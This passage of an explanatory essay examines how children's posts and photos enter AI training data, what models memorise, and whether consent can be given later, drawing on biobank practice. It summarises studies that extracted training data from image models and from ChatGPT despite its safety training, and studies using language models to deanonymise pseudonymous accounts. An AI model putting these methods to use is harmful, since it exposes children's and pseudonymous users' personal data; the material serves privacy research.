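Removing duplicates, by contrast, normally leaves one copy of a record in the corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed text, reports comparing documents across all its sources and dropping near-copies, partly because repetition makes models memorise more. If five crawls had each captured the same school newsletter, one copy would normally stay. If the reply in which a friend quoted Ana's post is on another page, with enough other text around the quotation, the software wouldn't treat the two pages as near-copies and would keep both.

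#### A first name, a school and a year

Many developers also filter out personal information, but the filters cover a fairly narrow range of details, which limits how well they protect children. The Common Pile's filter replaced e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) with placeholders. *The German Commons* (2025), on a corpus of German text, lists these as well as bank account numbers, credit card numbers and web addresses. The filter for FineWeb-2, a version of FineWeb covering more than 1,000 languages, removes only e-mail addresses and public IP addresses. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model that uses FineWeb-2, warns that names and phone numbers may remain.

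None of the three lists includes people's names. A line in a newsletter with Ana's first name, her school and the year 2012 would pass through all three filters unchanged. If the school office's e-mail address appeared below it, filtering would remove the address but leave the line about Ana.

E-mail addresses are easier to filter out than names, mostly for technical reasons. An address has a fixed format, with an @ in the middle, so a simple pattern can find it, while names have no fixed format. Software can recognise names, but deleting them all would remove Napoleon's as well as a pupil's. A line in a school newsletter can be sensitive because it combines a first name with a school and a year, and the school may have had only one Ana that year. A filter that looks for one type of item at a time will miss this combination.

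### A rough estimate for blogs

The share of a corpus that minors wrote on blogs is one fraction multiplied by another:

share of the corpus = blogs' share of the corpus × minors' share of the blog text

Wettig and colleagues supply the first number, 22.9%. Nobody has measured the second. The blogs of 2004 are a poor guide to it, because Common Crawl's archive also holds many later blogs, including those of travellers, cooks and consultants. A plausible low value is 1%. A fifth seems generous as a high one, given that adults outnumbered minors even in Burger and Henderson's young crowd. With 5% as a middle guess:

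- low: 22.9% × 1% ≈ 0.2%
- middle: 22.9% × 5% ≈ 1.1%
- high: 22.9% × 20% ≈ 4.6%

In a corpus of 200 billion tokens, this comes to about 0.5 to 9 billion tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, even the low figure is more than twice the length of the whole Blog Authorship Corpus.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the minors' share. If that share stays at 5% and only the quality filter changes, the result ranges from 0.8% to 1.3%. If the blogs' share stays fixed and the minors' share changes, the result varies twentyfold. Better classification of web pages would therefore hardly improve the estimate. A random sample of a few thousand blog pages, with the bloggers' ages traced from their profiles where possible, could narrow it considerably.

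Applying the same rates to forums and comment sections would add about a third to each figure. Fan fiction contributes less than its authors' youth might suggest, because all creative writing together makes up only 1.9% of this corpus. The estimate also leaves out everything that adults wrote about children, including the text on Rui's family blog. There is no comparable way to estimate the amount of such text, because an author's age does not show whether a text is about a child.

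### Posts held by social media platforms

Common Crawl does not collect pages that require a login, so its archive lacks much of social media. The platforms themselves hold those posts.

Some of this material comes from schools. American schools shared nearly 5 million public Facebook posts with photos of students between 2005 and 2020, according to a study of school accounts reported in District Administration, a magazine for school leaders. About 726,000 of the posts may identify a student by first and last name. Joshua Rosenberg, who co-wrote the study, said they might be the largest collection of publicly accessible, identifiable images of minors. Any pupil who was at least five in a photo from 2013 or earlier is now an adult.

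In September 2024 Meta's global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, told an Australian Senate committee that the company had trained AI on adults' public posts and photos going back to 2007. She said Meta did not use the accounts of people under 18. When a senator asked about public pictures of his children on his own account, she acknowledged that Meta would use those.

Meta's rule thus depends on the age of the account holder, not the age of the person in the picture. If Rui's parent had posted his photo publicly on Facebook instead of on a blog, the rule would not have protected him. The same would apply to a photo of Ana's class on her school's page.

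When Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on public posts in the EU, it again excluded public data from the accounts of under-18s. It also said it would train on people's questions to its chatbot, Meta AI, but not on their private messages with friends and family. The exclusion for minors, as worded, covered public data and did not mention teenagers' questions to the chatbot. Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents who link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account turn off training on the teenager's conversations.

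These rules are clearest for people who are minors today. If Ana, who was 14 in 2018, had posted publicly on Instagram that year, her account would now belong to an adult. At the Senate hearing, Claybaugh could not say whether Meta had used posts that today's adults made before they turned 18.

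## What a trained model keeps of one child

If Meta confirmed that it had trained a model on a post Ana wrote at 14, she would still not know whether the model could repeat any of it. It helps to separate four things, each with its own test.

| Term | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The record is in the training corpus | Search the corpus |
| Memorisation | The model stores the record closely enough that someone can reproduce or detect it | Check whether the model predicts the record better than similar records it never trained on |
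| Extraction | Someone gets the record back out of the model | Compare the model's output with the original |
| Influence | The model differs from the one that the same training would have produced without the record | Train one model with the record and one without it, and compare them |

Every training record has some influence, but for one page among billions it is probably smaller than the random differences between two training runs.

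Extracting a record from a model shows that the model memorised it, provided that the text was too long or too odd to guess and that the system didn't look it up online. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model didn't memorise the record, because a different prompt might have worked. Writing about the personal information in CommonPool, Hong and colleagues point out that including a record in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will memorise it or that anyone can extract it.

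Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measure extraction as a probability. They take 100 tokens of text, give the model the first 50, and calculate how likely it is to produce exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ that of the second given the first, and so on. Their product, p, shrinks quickly. Even if every correct token has a probability of 90%, the chance of getting all 50 right is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if p is at least 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. To rule out luck, they ran the same test on four books published after the models' training data ended, and only copyright notices and popular quotations met that threshold.

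Pictures need a looser test, since a generated image hardly ever matches a photo in every pixel. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) counts a picture as extracted if it is almost identical to a training image. A new, recognisable picture of Barack Obama does not count if it doesn't closely match a particular photo. A model can therefore show a person's face without having memorised any one photo in this sense.

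### Photos from Stable Diffusion, text from ChatGPT

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most-copied pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images for each, 175 million in all. They found near-copies of 109 training pictures, and 58% of these were photos with a recognisable person as the main subject. Most of the 109 had at least 100 near-duplicates among the 160 million training images. Because the team searched only among heavily copied pictures, this doesn't show that a model needs 100 copies of a picture to reproduce it.

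Google's Imagen, a larger model trained for longer on a smaller dataset, memorised more. The team recovered 23 of the 1,000 most-copied pictures in its training data. They also recovered three of the 500 pictures that least resembled the rest of that data, all three of which appeared only once. The same approach failed on 10,000 unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion's data. A model can therefore memorise a picture that appears only once in its training data, but this seems to be rare, and it is more likely if the picture is unusual.

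A test can often detect that a picture was used in training even when researchers cannot get the model to reproduce it. In experiments with small models and a dataset of 50,000 thumbnails, researchers could reproduce 2.5% of the pictures. A detection test correctly flagged 71% of the training pictures and wrongly flagged only 1% of pictures not used in training.

Later in 2023, another team recovered training text from ChatGPT. *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications* (Iyer, 2023) reported that $200 of queries had produced over 10,000 different passages word for word, including contact details of dozens of people. OpenAI's corpus is secret, so the researchers checked the output against nine terabytes of web text. Of 494 outputs they examined more closely, only 70 were in that text, but a web search found 150. The conference version, *Scalable Extraction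 of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes recovering thousands of training examples despite the extra training that teaches a chatbot to behave harmlessly.

### What makes a model memorise a record

These studies could show that a model had stored something, but not easily why, because the researchers hadn't chosen what went into the corpus. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted made-up biographies in a training corpus, each with details such as a birthplace, birth date, university and e-mail address, and then trained language models on it from scratch. They assigned each biography at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

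Each detection test compares a biography that was in the corpus with one that had zero copies there, and picks the one that was included. Guessing would be right half the time. On the largest model, with 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of text, the best of four tests was right 57% of the time for biographies planted once, 69% for four copies, 90% for sixteen, and practically always for 64.

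How easily someone can get a detail out of the model depends on how much they already know. Wei and colleagues tested a model of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens. When they supplied most of a biography that had appeared 16 times, they could recover the missing detail with close to 100% accuracy, but accuracy was much lower when they supplied only the name. This is some comfort, since a stranger who knows only Ana's name would learn less than someone who already knows her school and birthday.

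Larger Hubble models needed fewer copies to memorise a text, but texts with the same number of copies were memorised less strongly when the corpus held five times as much other text. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is the same share as 2,400 copies in 15 trillion, roughly the size of the corpus for Meta's Llama 3 models. The bigger Llama models would probably need fewer copies than that, because they have many times more parameters than Hubble's.

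How much a model keeps of a text also depends on when the text appears in training. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model had lost them by the end. Texts planted only in the last quarter left a stronger trace than the same texts spread throughout. The researchers suggest putting sensitive material early, but a developer who knew which pages were sensitive could leave them out.

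The copies don't have to be identical. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of each biography, and at high repetition the larger model produced more details from a name alone than it did after training on exact copies. Removing duplicates from a corpus would do little to prevent this. If hundreds of local papers each write their own story about a missing child, no two articles are near-copies, but they all repeat the child's name and town.

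The effect of rarity is less clear. Unusual pictures were easier to recover from Imagen, but an unusual string of characters isn't always easy for a language model to store. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested 483 real e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from a public training corpus. They gave Pythia language models the text just before each one and checked whether the model completed it exactly. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of them, and the smallest completed 2.7%. The largest model completed nearly 20% of the e-mail addresses but under 5% of the phone numbers.

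These rates don't apply to details that appear only once, because the sample came from everything the detection software had found. An address printed on thousands of pages was far more likely to be in the sample than one from a single school newsletter.

### Low averages and particular people

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had memorised very little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection the books came from, but it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. An average across a corpus therefore doesn't reliably show how much a model has memorised of any one book, or presumably of any one person's data.

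Anyone can download the parameters of all the models in that study. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) shows that book text can also be extracted from commercial systems. It covers only fourteen books and describes its results as a loose lower bound on what the models have memorised.

Recent findings on personal data differ. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports that birthdays, e-mail addresses and home addresses are common in C4 and particularly prone to leak from today's models. In the audit described in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google found no personal information in the outputs it classed as memorised.

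Part of the difference is that Google searched memorised text for personal information, while Subramani and colleagues started with personal information and tested whether the model had memorised it. If contact details are a tiny part of a corpus, Google's kind of audit can find none even when a model has stored some. The audit is good evidence that Gemma 3 rarely repeats personal data, but it can't establish that the model has stored nothing about a particular person.

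Image generators also still copy some training pictures. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) treats near-verbatim copying as an open problem and proposes a way to steer a model away from it. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) found that ordinary requests from ordinary users can bring back memorised content. A model may also store only part of a picture, which is harder to detect, according to earlier work summarised in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026).

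### The siblings' records

A model probably can't reproduce a line in a school newsletter with Ana's first name, her school and the year 2012 if the line appears only once in its training data. Even in Hubble, whose corpus was small by commercial standards, a single copy was hardly detectable. Her forum post has at most two copies, counting the friend's reply that quotes it, which is still far fewer than sixteen.

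Her class photo is also less likely to be extracted because it looks like most class photos. The same reasoning applies to Rui's photo, which is on one family blog. If it had become a popular joke and hundreds of sites had copied it, it would resemble the pictures extracted from Stable Diffusion, and a prompt close to its caption might reproduce it.

These are only likelihoods, and neither sibling can easily check what a model has stored about them. A chatbot that correctly names Ana's school may have looked it up or guessed, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has stored nothing. Researchers have started to measure what models hold about named individuals, but *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) uses people listed in Wikidata, a public database. It leaves everyone else to future work, including most people whose school once put them in a newsletter.

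### "Cannot forget"

In 2024, Human Rights Watch wrote in its first report, on Brazil, that AI models, including those trained on LAION-5B, can produce identical copies of their training material, such as medical records and photos of real people. LAION disputed that such models could reproduce personal data verbatim and, in a statement to Information Age, denied that they could leak private information.

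As a general denial, LAION's reply was wrong. Stable Diffusion had trained on LAION's pictures, and Nasr, Hayes and colleagues had published near-copies of some of them more than a year earlier. Around 63 of their 109 pictures showed a recognisable person. (The study offers no support for the part about medical records.)

LAION is probably right about most of the photos that Human Rights Watch found in the dataset, though. Human Rights Watch didn't report getting any of them out of a model. It also wrote that few people had originally seen many of the photos and that they didn't seem to turn up in online searches. If so, there were probably few copies, which makes extraction unlikely, although the photos' obscurity is also what made collecting them so objectionable.

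Human Rights Watch also claimed that current models cannot forget data they trained on, even if someone later removes it from the dataset. After LAION removed the reported photos, Human Rights Watch repeated that models trained on the earlier version "cannot forget the now removed images".

This is true of LAION's clean-up, which left existing models unchanged, but the claim is too strong if taken literally. Hubble's models forgot planted texts when training continued without them, and a model can't forget a photo it never memorised. Developers can also try to remove a record deliberately, but the methods work unevenly. Whether a model that has memorised a record legally contains personal data is a separate question.

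The dispute about copies also leaves out what may be the larger harm to children. Human Rights Watch argued that pictures of Australian children help a model produce realistic pictures of Australian children in general. The model can do this without storing any of the original pictures.

### What a model learns from many children

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2023) compares two image models trained on sets of pictures that did not overlap. When the sets were large enough, the two models learned nearly the same thing, and the images they generated were not copies of the training pictures.

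Leaving out Rui's photo would therefore make almost no difference to what a large model can draw, because it would have learned the same things from photos of other children. The model can depict a child because of all the children's photos together, and no single family can prevent that by refusing.

A developer could instead leave pictures of all children out of the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) studies models trained on data filtered this way. Ideally, such a model couldn't depict children at all and would depict everything else as well as before. But pictures of children also show mothers and playgrounds, so the filter removes examples of those too. The researchers expect this to have some effect on how a model represents them, even with larger datasets. That loss seems small next to the harm of abuse images,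 but current detection software also misses many of the children it would need to find.

Somebody can turn a model's general ability against a particular child by adding that child's picture. According to Human Rights Watch, a handful of photos, or even one, is enough for a convincing imitation. It also wrote that much of the content reported to eSafety in early 2026 was AI-generated, including sexualised deepfakes and face swaps of pupils and school staff. Earlier, at least 85 girls in Brazil reported that classmates had used AI tools to make sexually explicit fakes from their social media photos, and about 50 girls from Melbourne reported similar fakes in June 2024.

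Such a case is hard to trace back to a dataset. Information Age noted that nobody had established which systems the alleged Melbourne offender used. For the girls, it also matters little whether their own photos were ever in a training corpus, since the offender could take them straight from social media. If someone did this to Rui with the blog photo, taking down the blog beforehand might have helped, but removing him from every dataset wouldn't have.

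### Linking an old post to an adult

Text can also cause harm even if a model hasn't memorised it. Ana used a pseudonym on the forum in 2018, which protected her reasonably well for years because identifying a post's author took a skilled person hours. Language models have made this much easier.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, split the comments of individual Reddit users into an older and a newer set, separated by a one-year gap, and treated the two sets as different accounts. Their system then tried to match 5,000 older profiles to the right ones among 10,000 newer profiles. When set so that 99% of its answers were correct, it matched a third of the users, while an older technique matched almost none.

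In another test, Lermen and colleagues took the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people, which show their real names, and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They first removed names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. At the same 99% level, they found 45% of the people, compared with 0.1% for the older technique. The models may have been trained on some of these posts, but the researchers doubt that memorisation explains the result, because the models did better with more reasoning effort.

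Other work from 2026 supports this. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) revisited a well-known 2008 experiment that identified people from anonymous film ratings. With the fewest clues, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the original method. Writing can also reveal its author. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that, in very short scientific texts, models pick up signs of authorship that human reviewers can't reliably detect.

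These numbers probably overstate the danger to Ana. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who openly linked their accounts may be easier to find than people who wanted to stay hidden, and that two halves of one account tend to be alike. The Reddit users had also written far more than one post. In a test on film discussions, with 90% of its answers correct, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more in both.

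None of these studies tried to match childhood posts with an adult's accounts. A one-year gap is much shorter than the eight years between Ana's post and 2026, and people change more between 14 and 22 than most adults do in a year. One complaint about a teacher is unlikely to lead anyone to her. Someone who published fan fiction under one pseudonym from 13 to 17, with notes about school and family, has much more reason to worry.

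A model can also store a connection between a person's description and their username, though the evidence for this is weaker. Wei and colleagues planted chat logs under random usernames in the training data. When they described a person to their 8-billion-parameter model and offered ten usernames, it picked the right one 34% of the time for chats that had appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. When they gave it the username and asked for the description, it did little better than chance.

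Usually, though, a model doesn't need to have trained on Ana's post to identify her, because someone can give it the text. Deleting the post from the forum keeps it from people who look there, but anyone with an archived copy can still try to identify her, and can try again later with a better model.

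## Whether consent can be given later

Suppose in 2026 Ana finds her class photo in a copy of the dataset, with her name in the caption. She writes to a developer that trained a model on the dataset, and the developer asks whether she minds. If she says she doesn't mind, has she consented? Most of the useful thinking on this question comes from outside AI. Philosophers have argued over whether permission can come after the act, and medical researchers have had to decide what to do with blood samples and records from children who have since grown up.

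### What valid consent needs

Consent changes what one person may do to another. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of someone who asks to borrow a car to catch a flight. If the owner agrees, the borrower is no longer obligated not to take the car, although taking it may still be wrong for other reasons.

Consent is valid only if the person can understand the decision (capacity), knows what they are agreeing to (information), decides without undue pressure (voluntariness) and has a real option to refuse. Nobody connected with the siblings' records met all four conditions.

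At eight, Ana could not have understood what training on her class photo involved, but she probably could have by 14, when she wrote the forum post. Kasperbauer and Halverson (2021), in *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking*, describe a study of decisions about joining a biobank, a store of blood or tissue for research. After allowing for health literacy and affluence, the study found no significant difference in overall capacity between people aged 12 and 24. Teenagers don't always use that capacity well, and their values are still changing. But in 2018 Ana mainly lacked information, because nobody had told her about training.

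Ana's parents could have decided for her in 2012, but the school, if it asked them at all, asked only about its own website. The school had only the authority the parents had given it. A site owner's permission allows a crawler to visit the server, but it isn't consent from the people on the pages. By 2023 Ana could decide for herself and Rui could not, but the curator asked neither Ana nor Rui's parents.

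### What a parent can agree to

Medical research puts several limits on proxy consent. Under the Belmont Report of 1979, on which the US research rules are based, a child's objection can override it, with a few exceptions. Parents may also lack the authority to consent to some uses. *When Children Become Adults* (Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden, 2016) cites proposals that researchers should publish a full genome only with the person's own consent, though there is no consensus on where such limits lie.

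Proxy consent can also expire. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *Consent Guidance When Turning the Age of Majority* (2024), parental permission expires at 18 in most US states, so researchers must ask participants again unless they have a waiver. No such rule covers school photos. If one did, any consent Ana's parents gave would have expired in 2022, a year before the curator fetched the picture.

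Permission also covers only some uses, so agreeing to a school newsletter is not agreeing to model training. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain why. On her account, people share information in settings that have norms about who may pass it on, to whom and on what terms. Breaking those norms can violate privacy even if the information was never secret. A class photo in a newsletter goes from the school to families who want to see their children. If the photo is used for training, it also goes to companies the families may never have heard of, which use it to build a product.

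It is fair to object that the parents agreed to a public website, where any stranger could look. But accepting that strangers might look at a page is less than agreeing that a company may copy the picture and build something with it. Norms also change, and if everyone comes to expect scraping, it might seem acceptable just because companies have done it for long enough. Nissenbaum answers that a new practice must also serve the purposes of the setting, and an image generator does little to serve a school's purposes. A parent who posts a photo today has at least had some warning, which Ana's parents did not have in 2012.

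### Approving, permitting and withdrawing

Later consent can mean three different acts. Ana could approve the developer's use of her photo for training in 2023. She could permit its continued use in future datasets and models. Or she could withdraw permission. She might combine these, for example by accepting the 2023 training but refusing any further use.

Permission to use a photo in future models is ordinary consent in advance, even though the developer began using the photo years ago. Withdrawing consent is also familiar. In an example from the philosopher Dougherty, Bethany has agreed to let him cross her lawn but now objects. She can stop him from crossing again, but she can't undo a crossing he has already made.

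Unlike Bethany, Ana never gave permission, so if she says no at 22, she is refusing for the first time. Giesbertz and colleagues object to the word "re-consent" for the same reason, because a child whose parents enrolled them in a biobank has never consented before.

### The case that later consent is empty

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. Consent must come before the use.
2. It must be informed about that use.
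3. It is void if refusing would change nothing.
4. Once a developer has trained a model, refusing changes nothing.
5. So later consent is empty.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, rejects the first premise, even though it sounds true by definition. A graduate student cited a draft of his article in a dissertation and asked permission afterwards. Chwang didn't particularly want the student to cite it, but he didn't mind and said so. His reply looks like consent, and it came after the act.

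Chwang argues that the essential part of consent is not minding. A person who doesn't mind gives up the right to complain or demand compensation, and she can do this before or after the event. Being glad that something happened is different from not minding it. In one of his examples, a prankster throws somebody's bag into a river, unaware that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad and still demand compensation for the wet belongings. Likewise, Ana may enjoy using an image generator without having consented to its training on her photo.

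Chwang adds that having no attitude toward something is different from not minding it. A person who has never heard of a dataset hasn't approved of being in it, even if they might not object once they knew. That already rules out later approval for most of the people in these datasets.

#### Whether a later yes excuses the original act

Even if Ana approves, we can still ask whether the developer acted rightly in 2023. Chwang describes two ways of judging this. We can judge by what actually happened, in which case her approval would settle the matter as far as she is concerned, or by what the developer could reasonably have expected at the time. He borrows an example from John Stuart Mill, in which an officer seizes someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. The officer can be fairly confident that the person won't mind afterwards.

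A curator who uses software to collect billions of pictures doesn't know who is in them, and can at best expect that most people won't mind. The CommonPool audit implies roughly six million pictures of young children. Even if nine in ten of those show people who wouldn't mind, 600,000 show someone who would. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see the sense in them. Unlike the curator, the parent knows the child and is acting for the child's good.

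The way approval comes about can also undermine it. Chwang accepts that consent produced by brainwashing is worthless because it bypasses a person's reason, while values that come from a normal upbringing are usually fine. Growing up with chatbots and seeing nothing wrong with training on public photos is closer to upbringing than to brainwashing, but the case is harder when someone has merely given up objecting.

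Another doubt comes from Derek Parfit, who argued that the ties between a person's earlier and later selves can weaken, so that it may make sense to treat them almost as different people. Chwang mentions the idea but leaves it open. If it applied here, Ana's approval at 22 would be a little like proxy consent for the eight-year-old in the picture. Applying it to ordinary growing up seems a stretch. Even if it did apply, nobody else would have a better claim to decide, because Ana is the one who now has to live with the picture.

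So the first premise is wrong as a general rule, although Chwang's defence works best for small or well-meant acts. He thinks that in sexual matters a refusal usually outweighs consent given at another time. Some childhood records, such as the CommonPool picture of an unconscious child in hospital, may deserve similar treatment.

#### What Ana would need to know

The second premise is true, but it counts against earlier consent at least as much as later consent. In 2026 Ana can find out far more about model training than her parents could in 2012. Chwang makes a similar point about memory. People may forget the bad parts of an experience afterward, but they may also fail to think of them beforehand, so the better-informed decision should carry more weight.

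Ana still can't identify every company that has her photo or find out exactly what a model has retained from it. But if consent required that much detail, almost no biobank could obtain it, because nobody knows which studies will use a sample in 20 years. Permission for a broad kind of use, with the chance to change one's mind, seems a reasonable standard for both biobanks and AI training.

This premise does rule out treating silence as permission when nobody has told the person anything. The platform that hosts CommonPool links to a tool that lets people search for their data and have it removed. Hong and colleagues point out that scholars often don't regard such opt-outs as meaningful consent, because people must first know that they are in the dataset and then find and remove their data.

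#### Whether refusing changes anything

The third premise is true of permission for the future but not of approval. If the developer would carry on regardless of Ana's answer, asking her permission is a formality. But she can sincerely not mind something that nobody can undo, as Chwang didn't mind the citation. If she does mind, then by refusing, she keeps her complaint and any moral claim to compensation. Whether she has a legal claim is a separate matter.

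Someone who is asked later to approve the use of her childhood data may agree just to end the conversation if she believes her answer will change nothing. Her approval is then weak evidence of what she thinks. A developer that wanted an honest answer would tell her beforehand what it would do if she said no.

The fourth premise is the weakest. How far a developer can remove one photo's effects from a finished model is a technical question, but after a refusal the developer can still leave the photo out of its next training run and stop passing on copies. This matters quite a lot because developers replace their models often. A refusal in 2026 would come too late for the model from 2023 but in time for most of the models that companies will train during Ana's life.

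The sceptic's conclusion therefore holds only if somebody asks Ana about one finished model, won't change it whatever she answers, will offer her nothing if she objects, and has no plans to use the photo again.

### Keeping the choice for the adult

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future. Children cannot yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, and he thought parents and the state should hold these rights in trust until the child grows up. An adult can violate such a right long before the child could use it, by removing the options the child would later have chosen from.

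Giesbertz and colleagues apply the principle to biobanks. In their version, nobody should make unnecessary irrevocable decisions for a child, and the child should have the prospect of being contacted later to make their own decision.

"Unnecessary" and "irrevocable" are both useful tests for training data. Rui's parents could mostly reverse their decision to put his photo on the blog by taking it down. A developer that trains on the photo and then publishes the model's parameters can't reverse that decision. Training on the photo was also unnecessary, because the model would have been practically the same without it.

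A critic could reply that parents often close off parts of a child's future. They choose the child's first language and where the family lives, and nobody asks the child at 18 whether to undo those choices. By comparison, one photo in a dataset closes off hardly anything, since Ana can still take up any career or religion she likes.

Feinberg meant the principle to protect only some options. Ana has lost the choice of whether strangers may keep and use a picture of her as a child with her name on it. That choice still seems worth keeping for her, mainly because it would have been so easy to do. Under the principle, developers may use childhood records but should keep them in a form that they can find and delete when the adult objects. The principle is also a strong reason not to publish anything that might reproduce an identifiable child.

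### Blood samples and biobanks

Medical researchers have faced a version of this problem for decades. More than 200 US biobanks stored samples from minors as early as 2013, according to a study that Kasperbauer and Halverson cite. When the donors grow up, a biobank can do one of four things, which Giesbertz and colleagues set out as follows:

| Policy | What the biobank does when a donor comes of age | If the donor doesn't respond |
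|---|---|---|
| Thin opt-out | Nothing, but the donor may withdraw | It keeps the sample |
| Thick opt-out | Tells the donor and offers a chance to withdraw | It keeps the sample |
| Best-effort opt-in | Asks for consent | It keeps the sample |
| Strict opt-in | Asks for consent | It destroys the sample |

They recommend the thick opt-out in most cases. A thin one hardly respects the donor's autonomy, since people can't withdraw from something they don't know about. A strict opt-in would mean destroying the samples of willing donors who never replied. They think a strict opt-in may still suit riskier research or research involving commercial interests. Image datasets offer a thin opt-out at best, and companies use some of them commercially.

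Research programs differ in how they handle consent once children grow up. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* describes a Norwegian study of about 114,500 children, who each receive a letter at 18 explaining their rights and how to withdraw. Vanderbilt University's biobank, BioVU, decided to keep samples unless a parent or the grown child withdraws them. Boston Children's Hospital asks for consent again at 18 and allows no further research on the samples of people it can't reach. One US site had 13- to 17-year-olds tick a box to choose whether it should keep or destroy their sample if it couldn't find them later.

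US rules allow most of these approaches. In 2015, regulators proposed requiring researchers to ask for consent again and to destroy the samples if they couldn't get it, but dropped the idea because of the burden on research. An ethics board can now waive consent under certain conditions. *Anticipatory Waivers of Consent for Pediatric Biobanking*, by Hartsock, Schwartz and colleagues, proposes agreeing such waivers in advance because, it argues, many adolescents can already weigh the risks and benefits. Under this proposal, researchers could keep using samples from people who enrolled after the age of 12 if three attempts to contact them failed. People who enrolled earlier would have to consent as adults to stay in.

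#### Most people don't answer

When researchers do ask for consent later, few people refuse, but many never reply. The largest example comes from ALSPAC, a study of children born around Bristol in the early 1990s. *Using Data Linkage to Investigate Inconsistent Reporting of Self-Harm and Questionnaire Non-Response* describes how ALSPAC asked its participants, once they had turned 18, for permission to use their health records. *An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry* gives figures for a small register of children who had radiotherapy. *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* covers people who had joined lung cancer studies as adults and were later asked about a new use of their data.

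| Group | People approached | Agreed | Refused | Main reason for no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALSPAC, health records | 12,385 | 24.4% | 3.0% | 71.9% didn't respond |
| Radiotherapy register | 28 | 21% | 7% | 71% didn't respond |
| Lung cancer studies | 1,833 | 42.3% | 5.3% | 37.0% couldn't be found |

In the lung cancer studies, another 13.7% said they would return the form and never did. About nine in ten people who gave a clear answer agreed, in both those studies and ALSPAC, but that doesn't show what the others would have said. Researchers can get more replies by using better-designed materials and telephone reminders, as a randomised trial within ALSPAC found (*Professionally designed information materials and telephone reminders improved consent response rates*).

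So many people don't answer that the result depends mostly on how researchers count them. The radiotherapy register used to remove anyone who failed to answer three requests, and it lost 20 of 28 people that way. Its ethics board then changed the rule, and people who don't answer now stay in the register.

ALSPAC could report 24% agreement for health records and 97% for education records largely because it treated silence differently. About 3% refused in each case. *Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC) summary education attainment values* (Walsh, Mumme and Northstone, 2026) reports 13,238 "consent forms returned" for education records, with 12,839 participants allowing access and 399 objecting. *The types of school attended by the ALSPAC children from 1997 to 2011* (Tohidinik, Mumme and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study sent out 13,501 packs and knew of 263 that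 never arrived, which also leaves 13,238, so the total must include people who never replied. Both articles confirm that the education data cover people who simply didn't opt out.

Surveys suggest that young people want to be asked for consent again as adults, but would let their samples be kept if they couldn't be reached. Of 211 adolescents in British Columbia, 55% thought it important that a biobank ask again when they reached the age of majority, and 54% would let it keep the sample if it couldn't reach them. In an Australian survey of 30 adults who had given samples to a cancer biobank as children, most had forgotten about it, but 18 still wanted to be asked. These answers are about medical research, which many people are glad to help, so they are poor evidence of what people would say to a company that wanted to train an image generator.

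#### The newborn blood cases

Unlike biobanks, which usually ask parents first, American newborn screening programmes often don't ask, which makes them more like web scraping. Hospitals prick a baby's heel, put spots of blood on a card and test them for rare diseases, and many states keep the leftover blood.

In the Sixth Circuit's *Kanuszewski, et al. v. Mich. Dep't of Health & Hum. Servs* (2025), four parents and their nine children challenged Michigan's programme. The state passes leftover spots to a biobank that intends to keep them for 100 years. Since 2010 it has asked parents before using the spots for research, but it doesn't ask about storage. According to CBS News, the case depended partly on whether parents feel truly informed by a form they receive around the time of birth. Parents, or the children once they are adults, can have the spots returned or destroyed, but the state keeps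 the data about the child either way.

The families won most of their claims in the trial court but lost them on appeal in June 2025. The appeal judges held that storing blood isn't medical care, so it didn't interfere with the parents' right to direct their children's care. They also held that storage wasn't a search, because it revealed nothing about the child. To prove an unlawful seizure, the families needed a property interest in the blood spots, and they had cited no legal authority for one. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Justices Won't Consider Michigan Newborn Blood Screening Case*, 2026).

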